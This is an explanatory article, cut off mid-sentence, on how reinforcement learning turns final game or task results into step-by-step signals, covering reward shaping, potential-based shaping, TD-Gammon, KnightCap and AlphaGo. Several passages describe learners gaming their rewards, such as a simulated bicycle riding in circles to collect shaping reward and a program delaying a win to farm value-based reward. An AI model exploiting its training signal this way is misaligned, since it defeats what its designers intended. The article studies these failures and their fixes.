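# Learning from sparse outcomes: how AI systems turn a final result into step-by-step training signals

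## The problem of learning from a final result

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns by trial and error to collect more of them. In many tasks, the only reward that can be defined with confidence comes at the end. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a robot either puts the cup on the shelf or does not. Such a result is usually reliable, but it gives very little information about which actions produced it. Researchers have spent decades looking for ways to turn the final result into guidance for every step, preferably without a designer having to define rewards for partial progress.

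### A chess game as a learning problem

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A complete game is an *episode*, and the reward at its end is an *outcome reward*. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing moves. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, so a program may play the same position differently in two games.

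The *return* is the total reward over an episode:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. In a game that the program wins, every term except the last is zero and the return is 1. Researchers often multiply each later reward by a further factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Setting γ = 1 means no discounting.

That choice can matter more than it seems to. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle in which a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while the robot shows no improvement. An escape in ten steps and an escape in ten thousand both return exactly 1, so the reward doesn't favour speed. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would give faster escapes a higher return.

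*Credit assignment* means working out how much each earlier action contributed to the final result. A player who wins in forty moves may have blundered on move twelve but still receives +1 for the win. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains the difficulty with a learner that turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, and is then punished because the bicycle has fallen over. It is very hard to tell which turns contributed to the fall and which ones helped. Because the punishment is a single number, even a learner that had found the faulty turn would not know whether it should have turned harder or not at all.

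Learning from results alone can still work. Randløv's group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle, and its only feedback was a punishment for each fall. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. After about 500 falls, on average, the learner could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, when the researchers ended training. Randløv also noted that a person who knew only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess program the same way, from wins, losses and draws, though nobody had yet tried.

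Many methods for credit assignment rely on a *value function*, a learned prediction of the return still to come from a given position. If a program wins 70% of its games from some middlegame position, loses 20% and draws the rest, the value of that position is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The value depends on the policy as well as the position, since a stronger player would win more often from the same place. The simplest way to estimate it is to average the returns that followed each visit to the position, and this average converges on the true value as visits accumulate. Chess has far too many positions for that, so programs instead fit a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The quality of the estimates then depends heavily on how well the function generalizes to positions the program has never seen.

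A program that predicts its return can judge a move before the final result is known. If the predicted return drops from 0.6 to 0.4, something probably went wrong around that point. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) used these differences between successive predictions to assign credit. TD-Gammon later used this approach to learn backgammon from wins and losses. Another method, RUDDER, divides a delayed reward among earlier moves.

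By convention, the value of a finished game is zero, even when the program has won, because a value counts only the reward still to come. The program receives the +1 reward on the winning move itself.

### The temptation to reward subgoals

A program starts with no useful forecast and needs many episodes to learn one. Its rewards are also sparse, which means that few states or actions lead to a nonzero reward, as an online textbook from the University of Queensland explains. A program acting at random may take a very long time to reach its first success, and until then every episode looks equally bad. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*. In chess, the obvious intermediate reward is a few points for each captured piece.

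Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals. They argue that a chess program should earn reward only for winning, never for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program that earns points for captures might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. They write that the reward should convey to the program "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They would instead put prior knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value function.

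The chess case is hypothetical, but the standard real example involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) moved on from balancing to a composite task in which the learner had to stay upright and also ride to a goal. A punishment for falling doesn't indicate where the goal is, so they used shaping, which adds extra rewards. According to *ELLA* (2021), a paper on guiding exploration with language, the learner rode in circles and collected the extra reward again and again.

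*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the general reason why early attempts at shaping went wrong in this way. If a program earns a positive reward for entering a region and loses nothing for leaving, it can increase its total reward by returning as often as possible. A rider who earns points for approaching a goal, and loses none for moving away, gains points on every lap.

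The bicycle's designers could easily see the problem because the bicycle rode in circles without getting anywhere. A chess program that slightly favored captures would be harder to diagnose, since it would just look mediocre. Hand-designed reward terms are still used for bicycles, and *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a controller for an autonomous one.

### Forecasts and payments

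If designers are bad at choosing intermediate rewards, the natural alternative is to learn the intermediate signal from results. How well this works depends heavily on how the training procedure uses that signal.

A value function forecasts reward. A program can use the forecast to choose or judge a move, but the forecast is not added to the return, so reaching a position with a value of 0.9 does not give a reward of 0.9. A *learned reward* is a score that a trained model produces and the training procedure treats as reward, so the learner's goal is to maximise the total of these scores. Inverse reinforcement learning, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats as a central example of learning a reward from data, infers the reward from observed behaviour rather than from results.

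The same trained neural network could serve as a forecast or as a learned reward, but its mistakes would have different consequences. Training corrects a wrong forecast by moving it towards the results that follow. The learner's success doesn't correct a wrong reward in this way, because success now means getting a high score. Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the true result as well as the score, or by retraining the model that produces the score, but the learner still has an incentive to seek a high score for its own sake.

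There is a safe way to turn a forecast of the final result into step-by-step rewards, and it works even when the forecast is bad.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found it in 1999. Choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state, and call that number the state's potential. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a next state s′, add to its ordinary reward the amount

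F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that these additions leave the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* restates the result to say that shaping of this form always preserves the whole set of optimal policies, so policies that tied for best still tie.

The proof is a cancellation, and Grześ writes it out for episodes that end. Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_N, and let γ = 1 for the moment. The added rewards sum to

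[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends survive. With discounting the same thing happens, and the shaped return comes to

G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the original return. The learner has no influence over Φ(s₀), because the episode's starting state precedes its first action. That leaves the term for the final state. If Φ is zero there, the term vanishes, and every episode from the same start has its return shifted by the same constant. Subtracting a constant from every return cannot change which policy has the highest average.

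The requirement that the final state have a potential of zero is easy to overlook, and Grześ shows what happens without it. Suppose that from a state with potential 0, one action leads to an end state with no reward and a second action leads to a different end state with a reward of 100. The second action is clearly better. But if the first end state has a potential of 1,000 and the second has a potential of 10, then with γ = 1 the shaped reward is 1,000 for the first action and 110 for the second, so the preference reverses. The same happens for any γ above 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the end. The requirement also applies when the designer cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, because the state where an episode stops counts as an end state in the sum.

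Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, again with γ = 1. Under this formula, the bicycle earns 10 for moving ten metres closer to the goal and loses 10 for moving ten metres farther away. Riding in a circle back to the starting point therefore earns a total of 0.

For chess, Φ can be the program's learned value function. Suppose the program wins a short game, which gives a result of 1. Its estimates before its four moves are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, and Φ is zero once the game is over. In the last column, the third estimate is 0.9 instead of 0.4.

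| Move | Change in estimate | Shaped reward | Shaped reward if the third estimate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 (wins) | 0.9 to 0, plus the result of 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The total is the result minus the opening estimate, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. From the same opening, a draw would total −0.5 and a loss −1.5, so the gaps between the three results are unchanged. The program now has a number for every move instead of one for the whole game.

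Suppose the position after the second move was bad and its value should have been about 0.4. With the mistaken value of 0.9, the second move gets +0.3 when it should have gotten −0.2, and the third move, which rescued the game, gets nothing. A wrong Φ misplaces credit among the moves but does not change the goal, because the total for the game is still 0.5.

The theorem concerns which policy is best. It does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy quickly, or within a realistic training budget. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. A good potential is close to the true values and steers exploration towards promising states early. The slides also give a converse result that for shaping rewards without the potential-based form,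 there is some task in which a learner can exploit them. This does not mean that every hand-designed bonus will cause trouble in the task it was made for.

Potential-based shaping is connected to Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge in the initial value function. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no shaping but starts with value estimates based on Φ. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. Potential-based shaping is in effect a first guess about values, which the learner can correct through experience, even though it is applied through the reward.

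If the extra rewards are cancelled, a learner that gets most of the way to a goal and then fails ends with no more total reward than one that never started. This is a drawback for designers who want to encourage near misses. *ELLA* cancels the extra rewards only in successful episodes, because cancelling them in failed episodes too might lose much of the gain in learning speed. It then uses a scaling factor to limit how much reward a failed episode can receive.

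Chess also has two players, and the best policy for one depends on what the other does. With several players, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Grześ reports that two research groups independently extended the theorem to this setting, showing that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. The potential must still be zero at the end of a finite episode, because otherwise shaping can create a new equilibrium.

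### Paying the estimate itself

All of this depends on rewarding each move by the *change* in the estimate. If each move earned the estimate itself, the program could earn more by delaying a win than by winning. Suppose it has a winning move available in a position with an estimated value of 0.9. Winning at once earns 1, but waiting for three moves at 0.9 each and then winning earns 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.7. Waiting for ten moves and then drawing earns 9. Under potential-based shaping, which rewards the change, each of those waiting moves would earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

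Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse the same mistake in a continuing task, one with no final step, where a policy is judged by its average reward per step. Their example has three states. In the common state, the learner gets a reward of 0 and usually has to wait a long time to leave. It then moves to an intermediate state, a means of reaching the goal, where it gets a reward of −1 for each step it spends there. From there it can reach the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy passes straight through the intermediate state every time.

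If the training reward is M/20 in the intermediate state, to reflect that state's value, the learner can stay and collect M/20 on every step, or it can go on, collect M once, and wait a long time again. When the wait is much longer than twenty steps, staying yields more training reward. The learner then stays forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward produces this outcome if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

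The paper disputes the idea that mixing some value into a reward only nudges the learner towards doing the task as a person would, though that may be what happens in some environments. It proves its theorem only for the three-state example and leaves a general version to future work. It also names two features that should make a task vulnerable: the learner cannot revisit the high-reward states often, and it can linger in states with high value but below-average reward. The chess position above has both, since a game can be won only once and a winning position can be held for many moves.

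This mistake can happen by accident. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer and fit a reward that explains their choices. People naturally prefer a stretch that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way, but the fitting method assumes they considered only the reward already received, then comparisons between single steps yield the value function, up to a constant. Training would then use that function as the reward.

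### Three kinds of proxy error

A *proxy error* is a gap between the signal a system is trained on and what its designers want. Learned signals can have three kinds of proxy error, and each needs a different fix.

An *outcome error* occurs when the recorded result differs from what the designers want. For example, the maze robot's designers wanted a fast escape but recorded only whether the robot escaped. Better forecasting would not fix this, because even a value function that predicted the recorded result perfectly would not train the robot to escape faster.

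An *estimation error* occurs when the learned signal mispredicts the result, like the 0.9 in the table that should have been 0.4. More episodes tend to shrink these errors, at least in positions the program visits often. Errors in positions it rarely reaches can persist because few results are available to correct the forecast. While an estimation error lasts, it misplaces credit and can misdirect exploration, but with potential-based shaping it doesn't change which policy is best.

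A *changed optimum* occurs when using the learned signal as reward makes a different policy the best one. The circling bicycle shows this error with a hand-designed reward, and the program that waits in a winning position shows it with a learned one. Making the estimate more accurate does not fix the error. When a winning move is available, correcting the estimate raises it from 0.9 to 1, so a program that receives the estimate as reward at each move gets 4 instead of 3.7 for waiting three moves before it wins.

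## TD-Gammon learns backgammon from wins and losses

A program that learns only from final results can't correct its forecasts until the game ends. It can learn sooner by using each new forecast of the result to correct the previous one, since the later forecast is based on more of the game. Arthur Samuel of IBM used this idea in a checkers program in the 1950s, three decades before Sutton generalized the method.

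### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. The program then worked backwards from those positions, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. This procedure, called minimax, produced a "backed-up" score for the current position. A backed-up score is usually more reliable than one calculated directly from the current position, because it takes the next few moves into account.

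At each turn the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the backed-up score of the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the program had undervalued the earlier position and should have given more weight to the terms that favoured the position and less to those that counted against it. A negative delta suggested the opposite. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of delta, and set the weights from those correlations.

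The program never altered one term, piece advantage, which compared the two sides' pieces and valued kings and ordinary men in a three-to-two ratio. Samuel needed this fixed term because a scoring function can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. If it gives every position a score of 0.3, each score matches the next, delta is always zero, and the program has nothing to learn. Samuel's own example, in a footnote, is a program that counts the squares on the checkerboard. Piece advantage rules this out because its value changes during play, so the other terms have to anticipate those changes.

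The anchor, piece advantage, also determines what the program learns to do. Samuel noted that reversing its sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. Piece advantage is a good guide to winning at checkers, but it is a designer's guess, and comparing scores with later scores cannot show where that guess is wrong.

Wins and losses played a smaller part in the training. Samuel had two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta switched to Alpha's scoring function. After three failures, Alpha's largest weight was set to zero to move it away from weights that weren't working. A result could therefore count for or against a whole scoring function, but it didn't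 directly correct the score of any position.

After 28 games, people who had played the program described it as a better-than-average player, though its learning was erratic. The opponent's blunders often misled it because they also produced a positive delta, so Samuel made the corrections smaller when delta was positive. He also found that credit went to the positions just before a spectacular move instead of the quiet moves that had prepared it. Letting delta build up over several moves reduced this problem but risked giving credit to moves too far back.

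### The TD(λ) update

Sutton's temporal-difference method kept Samuel's comparison of successive estimates and added the actual result at the end. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied it to backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions along a track. A player who lands on a lone opposing piece "hits" it and sends it back to the far end. Players can also build blockades to hold up their opponent. The first player to take all their pieces off the board wins, and the win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any off. There are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the possible continuations by several hundred. That makes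 the deep look-ahead of chess programs impractical, so a backgammon program depends heavily on how well it judges a position.

Tesauro's network takes a position as input and produces an estimate Y of the expected outcome. Its behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, or weights. After each move, the TD(λ) algorithm (the Greek letter is lambda) changes every weight w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) [∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇Y₁]

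The first factor, α, is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The difference Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ is the new estimate minus the old one, like Samuel's delta. Each ∇Y in the brackets is a gradient, which measures how much the estimate for that position would rise if the weight rose slightly. A weight that did not affect an estimate therefore gets no correction for it. The decay λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly earlier positions count in the correction.

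At the end of the game there is no next estimate, so the result z replaces it and the difference becomes z − Yₜ. The formula uses the outcome only at this step.

For example, let Y be White's chance of winning and let the evaluator be a weighted sum. One of its weights, currently 0.2, has a gradient of 1 when White holds a certain blocking point and 0 otherwise. Let α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. White wins a three-position game in which the last estimate was 0.4.

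| Position | White holds the point | Gradient | Decay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 1.25 |

The final difference is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.075 and becomes 0.275. If White had lost, z would have been 0 and the difference −0.4, so the weight would have fallen by 0.05. In TD-Gammon, the gradients vary from position to position because the network is nonlinear. The network also has four outputs, for an ordinary win and a gammon by each side, and z has four matching components.

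With λ = 0, only the third position would have counted, and the change would have been 0.06. With λ = 1, the first position would have counted in full, and the change would have been 0.12. Over a whole game, λ = 0 moves each estimate towards the next one, while λ = 1 moves it towards the final result (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000, *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*). Early in training, the later estimates are little better than guesses, which is a reason to start with a high λ. Tesauro suggests lowering it as training goes on.

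Because the rules of the game determine the final result, z, the method doesn't need a fixed reference such as piece advantage. An evaluator that scored every position 0.3 would be 0.7 too low after every win and 0.3 too high after every loss, and those errors would change its weights.

The differences in the formula resemble the step-by-step rewards of potential-based shaping, but TD-Gammon uses them only to correct its forecasts, never as rewards.

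### What the network learned

During training, the same network chose the moves for both sides. It scored every position it could reach with the current roll and picked the best one for the player whose turn it was. The weights started out random, so the network played badly at first, and early games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play.

Tesauro first gave the network only the number of each side's pieces at each location on the board. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit opposing pieces, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build new points. Subtler ideas took tens of thousands of games. The best of these networks had 40 hidden units, the internal nodes between input and output, and trained for 200,000 games. It played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon.

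Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. It had learned from a database of expert games, and its inputs included the raw board and hand-made features that encoded expert concepts. The self-taught network had neither the games nor the features, yet it matched Neurogammon. This is the clearest evidence in Tesauro's experiments that game results alone can teach a network to judge individual positions usefully.

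Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs, and the networks played much better than Neurogammon. These were the versions that played human experts.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
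| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Dice luck strongly affects results over a few dozen games, so the exact order of these scores is weak evidence. The improvement also has more than one cause, since version 2.0 had both much more training and a two-step look-ahead. Still, experts who analyzed the program's play also found it strong. Robertie, a former world champion, judged that version 2.1 came within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, analyzed dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgment was far better than his own, though he could still outplay it in some technical positions.

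TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For some thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed for the chance to build a strong point quickly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated slotting below splitting the two pieces at the back. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. By 1995 splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting in tournaments.

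That analysis was a "rollout", in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the results. Using a rollout to support TD-Gammon's preferences is somewhat circular when TD-Gammon also makes the moves in it. But a rollout counts actual wins and losses, which makes it a better check than the network's own estimate. Experience with an earlier commercial program had also suggested that even mediocre players give reliable rollouts in most positions. The tournament results did not depend on TD-Gammon's play.

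### Hand-made inputs and hand-made rewards

Tesauro added features such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. These came from human experts, so the strongest versions of TD-Gammon started with some backgammon knowledge. But the program earned no points for a strong blockade. Blockade strength was only an input that the network could use to predict the result, and training could reduce its influence if blockades mattered less than the experts believed.

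In backgammon, the 7 point is a valuable location early in the game because it blocks the opponent and gives the player a place to land, but holding it becomes a liability once the player's other pieces are home. TD-Gammon began with the crude rule that holding points is good and later learned that the 7 point's value depends on where the other pieces are. If a designer had rewarded it for holding the 7 point, the reward would have continued even when the right move was to leave. Sutton and Barto advise putting prior knowledge into the value function instead of the reward, which in this case lets the network learn to value positions differently from the experts.

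### Wrong estimates and well-ranked moves

TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro's explanation for why it still played well is that the program only has to rank moves, and the errors largely cancel when it compares them.

Each candidate move changes the same starting position slightly, so the resulting positions are similar. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs. Suppose two moves are worth 0.20 and 0.16 points, and the network values them at 0.32 and 0.27. Both estimates are more than a tenth of a point too high, but the network still ranks the better move higher.

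The cancellation only helps with comparisons. Backgammon players can also offer to double the stakes, and that decision depends on how good the position is. TD-Gammon did not learn doubling in training. Instead, Tesauro fed its estimates into a formula from the 1970s, where errors in the estimates do not cancel. Robertie found minor doubling errors in the program's play, though Tesauro doesn't say whether inaccurate estimates caused them.

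### What the dice contributed

A program that learns by playing itself may encounter only the positions its own strategy leads to. It can settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against an opponent playing the same way. Tesauro cites earlier work that found such problems in checkers and Go, which have no element of chance. In backgammon, the dice keep forcing play into new positions, so the network trains on a much wider range of games than its own moves alone would produce.

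The dice also help end the game. Pieces move backwards only when an opponent hits them, and even two random players eventually finish. In a game without dice, two random networks might repeat the same moves forever and never reach a result to learn from.

Chance also makes the value function easier to learn. In backgammon, a small change in position usually makes a small change in the probability of winning. In chess, by contrast, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and moving one pawn can change the result. A simple weighted sum of the raw board features can beat a typical human beginner at backgammon, and Tesauro found that his networks learned roughly such a sum first and more complicated relationships later. He doubted that a weighted sum would give a comparable start in chess or Go.

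### Pollack and Blair's objection

In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair raised the possibility that backgammon suits learning so well that almost any method might have worked. They developed the idea in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998). They trained a network similar to TD-Gammon's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, by simple hill-climbing.

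Their method starts with a "champion" whose weights are all zero. It adds a little random noise to make a challenger, and the two play a short match. To reduce the effect of luck, the games come in pairs with the same dice and the sides reversed. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, the champion's weights move 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later in training the challenger has to win five out of six, and then seven out of eight.

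This procedure does not assign credit to individual moves or predict results. Even so, after 100,000 rounds the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best players reached about 45%. The researchers believed this was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, the forerunners of TD-Gammon. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped but was not essential.

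They credited self-play and the game itself. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. When they trained champions against fixed opponents instead, the champions soon had little left to learn from the weak opponent, and the strong one was at first too hard to beat. All of these runs did worse than self-play. They also found that the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit or block each other. A bad early move rarely settles the game, so later moves still affect the result and the learner can learn from them.

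Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) by running his 1992 networks against Pubeval under the same conditions. The network with 20 hidden units, almost identical in design to Pollack and Blair's, won about 56% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60%. By his estimate, the difference between 56% and the 40–45% won by Pollack and Blair's network corresponds to 400 to 550 rating points, which is about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

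Tesauro also proposed, as a working hypothesis, that hill-climbing had failed to teach the network how board features interact. Pubeval scores positions with a weighted sum of raw board features, using one set of weights for general play and another for the final race. A network that learned how features interact should beat it, but hill-climbing had not produced one that could even match it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still so small when progress stopped that the network behaved like a simple weighted sum. He left open whether longer training would help.

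Tesauro's reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached the same level. It is much weaker against the claim that backgammon is unusually easy to learn by self-play. Tesauro had partly made that claim himself when he described the role of the dice. Pollack and Blair advised trying the weakest possible method on a task before crediting a stronger one, and never said that hill-climbing was as good as reinforcement learning in general. By their standard, temporal-difference learning explains much of TD-Gammon's strength but not why self-play worked at all.

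### KnightCap and the contrast with chess

Chess, unlike backgammon, has no dice, and a position that looks excellent can be lost to a tactic three moves deep. A chess program therefore needs to search well ahead and judge a position by the evaluation at the end of the search. Baxter and colleagues adapted TD(λ) to this kind of search in a method they called TDLeaf. From each position in the game, the program uses minimax to find the best line of play for both sides. It scores the current position by evaluating the last position in that line, so TDLeaf compares and corrects the evaluations of those last positions. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, Samuel had already recognised and solved this problem, and later researchers seem to have forgotten it.

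Baxter and colleagues tested TDLeaf in their chess program KnightCap. They set the value of a pawn to 1, a knight or bishop to 4, a rook to 6 and a queen to 12, and set every other weight to zero, so KnightCap could count material but not evaluate king safety or pawn structure. It played both people and computers on the Free Internet Chess Server. After 25 games without learning, its rating was about 1650, the level of a decent club player. The researchers then turned learning on, with λ = 0.7 and wins, draws and losses scored as 1, 0 and −1. After 308 games and three days, its rating was 2150, comparable to a human master.

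Two details of the KnightCap experiment relate to problems Samuel had. KnightCap also risked learning from its opponents' blunders, so it ignored any rise in its evaluation unless it had predicted the opponent's move. The researchers fixed the value of a pawn, but only to make the other weights easier to read. When they let it vary, it fell by less than 7% over 1,764 games. Because KnightCap learned from real results, it did not need a fixed material value to keep its evaluations from drifting.

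KnightCap did benefit from the hand-made piece values it started with in the main experiment. It could revise those values as it played, and its reward was still the result of the game. In another run, every weight began at the value of a pawn, so a queen was worth no more than a doubled pawn. KnightCap started that run with a rating of about 1250 and gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 games. Even the successful version routinely lost badly to faster programs that searched more deeply.

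KnightCap's opponents also affected how well it learned. Players on the server preferred to face others of similar strength, so KnightCap's opponents got stronger as it improved. When Baxter and colleagues started again from the same piece values and trained KnightCap for 600 games against itself, that version scored only 11% in a 100-game match against the one that had learned online. Because chess has no dice, its games against itself were too similar. Baxter and colleagues suggest that stronger opponents could force KnightCap into positions it misjudged, while in self-play it tended to miss the mistakes that other players would exploit. AlphaZero later learned chess by combining self-play with tree search.

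## AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go from game results

In late 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero. The program started from random play with no built-in chess strategy and trained only on games against itself, a method that had worked poorly for KnightCap. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The same algorithm learned Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory, and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. The only reward was the game's result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

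### The hand-built evaluation that AlphaZero did without

The Stockfish of 2016 judged a position much as Samuel's checkers program had, with a weighted sum:

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. The features included material, with separate piece values for the middlegame and the endgame. Others covered the square each piece stood on, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. With made-up weights, a player who is one pawn ahead (+1.0) and has both bishops (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.6) would score +0.7.

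A sum like this is only accurate in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side appears to be a queen ahead, but the other is about to recapture. Stockfish therefore played out pending captures and checks before applying the formula. It searched ahead with alpha-beta, a form of minimax that skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and used many chess-specific rules to decide which lines to search more deeply. It could also look up moves in an opening book and in tables of perfect play for endgames with six or fewer pieces.

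AlphaZero replaced the evaluation formula and the rules for ordering moves with one neural network, and it replaced alpha-beta search with a more general search method.

### AlphaGo and the trouble with one result per game

AlphaZero descends from AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, which did use human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict strong players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network predicted the human move in 57% of the positions held back for testing.

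They then improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure changed the weights ρ (rho) in proportion to

z × ∂log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for every move a that the network had played in a position s. The derivative gives the direction that makes the move more likely, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game therefore becomes more likely, including the blunders, and every move in a lost game becomes less likely, including the good ones. This is credit assignment at its crudest, and it works only because good moves appear in won games more often than bad ones do. Even so, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained on human moves.

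AlphaGo also had a value network, which predicted the winner from a position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games and labelled every position with the game's result. A Go game lasts about 150 moves, and successive positions differ by a single stone, so the training data contained long runs of nearly identical positions with the same label. The network memorised the results of particular games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

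To fix this, the researchers generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a separate game. The network's error rose to 0.226 on the training positions but fell sharply to 0.234 on new ones, which it was meant to evaluate.

AlphaGo combined both networks with a tree search and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. In March 2016 a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Inside the search, the policy network trained only on human moves worked better than the stronger one improved by self-play, which suggested that human games would be hard to give up. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because human players consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to find a single best one.

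AlphaGo Zero (2017) trained without the human games anyway. It started from random weights and learned only by self-play. Its policy was trained on the results of its own searches, which gave weight to several possible moves. It still used the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so each position supplied eight training examples. AlphaZero dropped this step because chess lacks that symmetry, since pawns move only forward and castling differs on the two sides.

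### One training cycle

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a list of move probabilities, p, and the other is a value, v, which estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. Before each training move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. A simulation follows one line of play through the tree of possible continuations. AlphaGo's rule for choosing the next move in that line, which AlphaZero kept in outline, is to take the move with the highest total of

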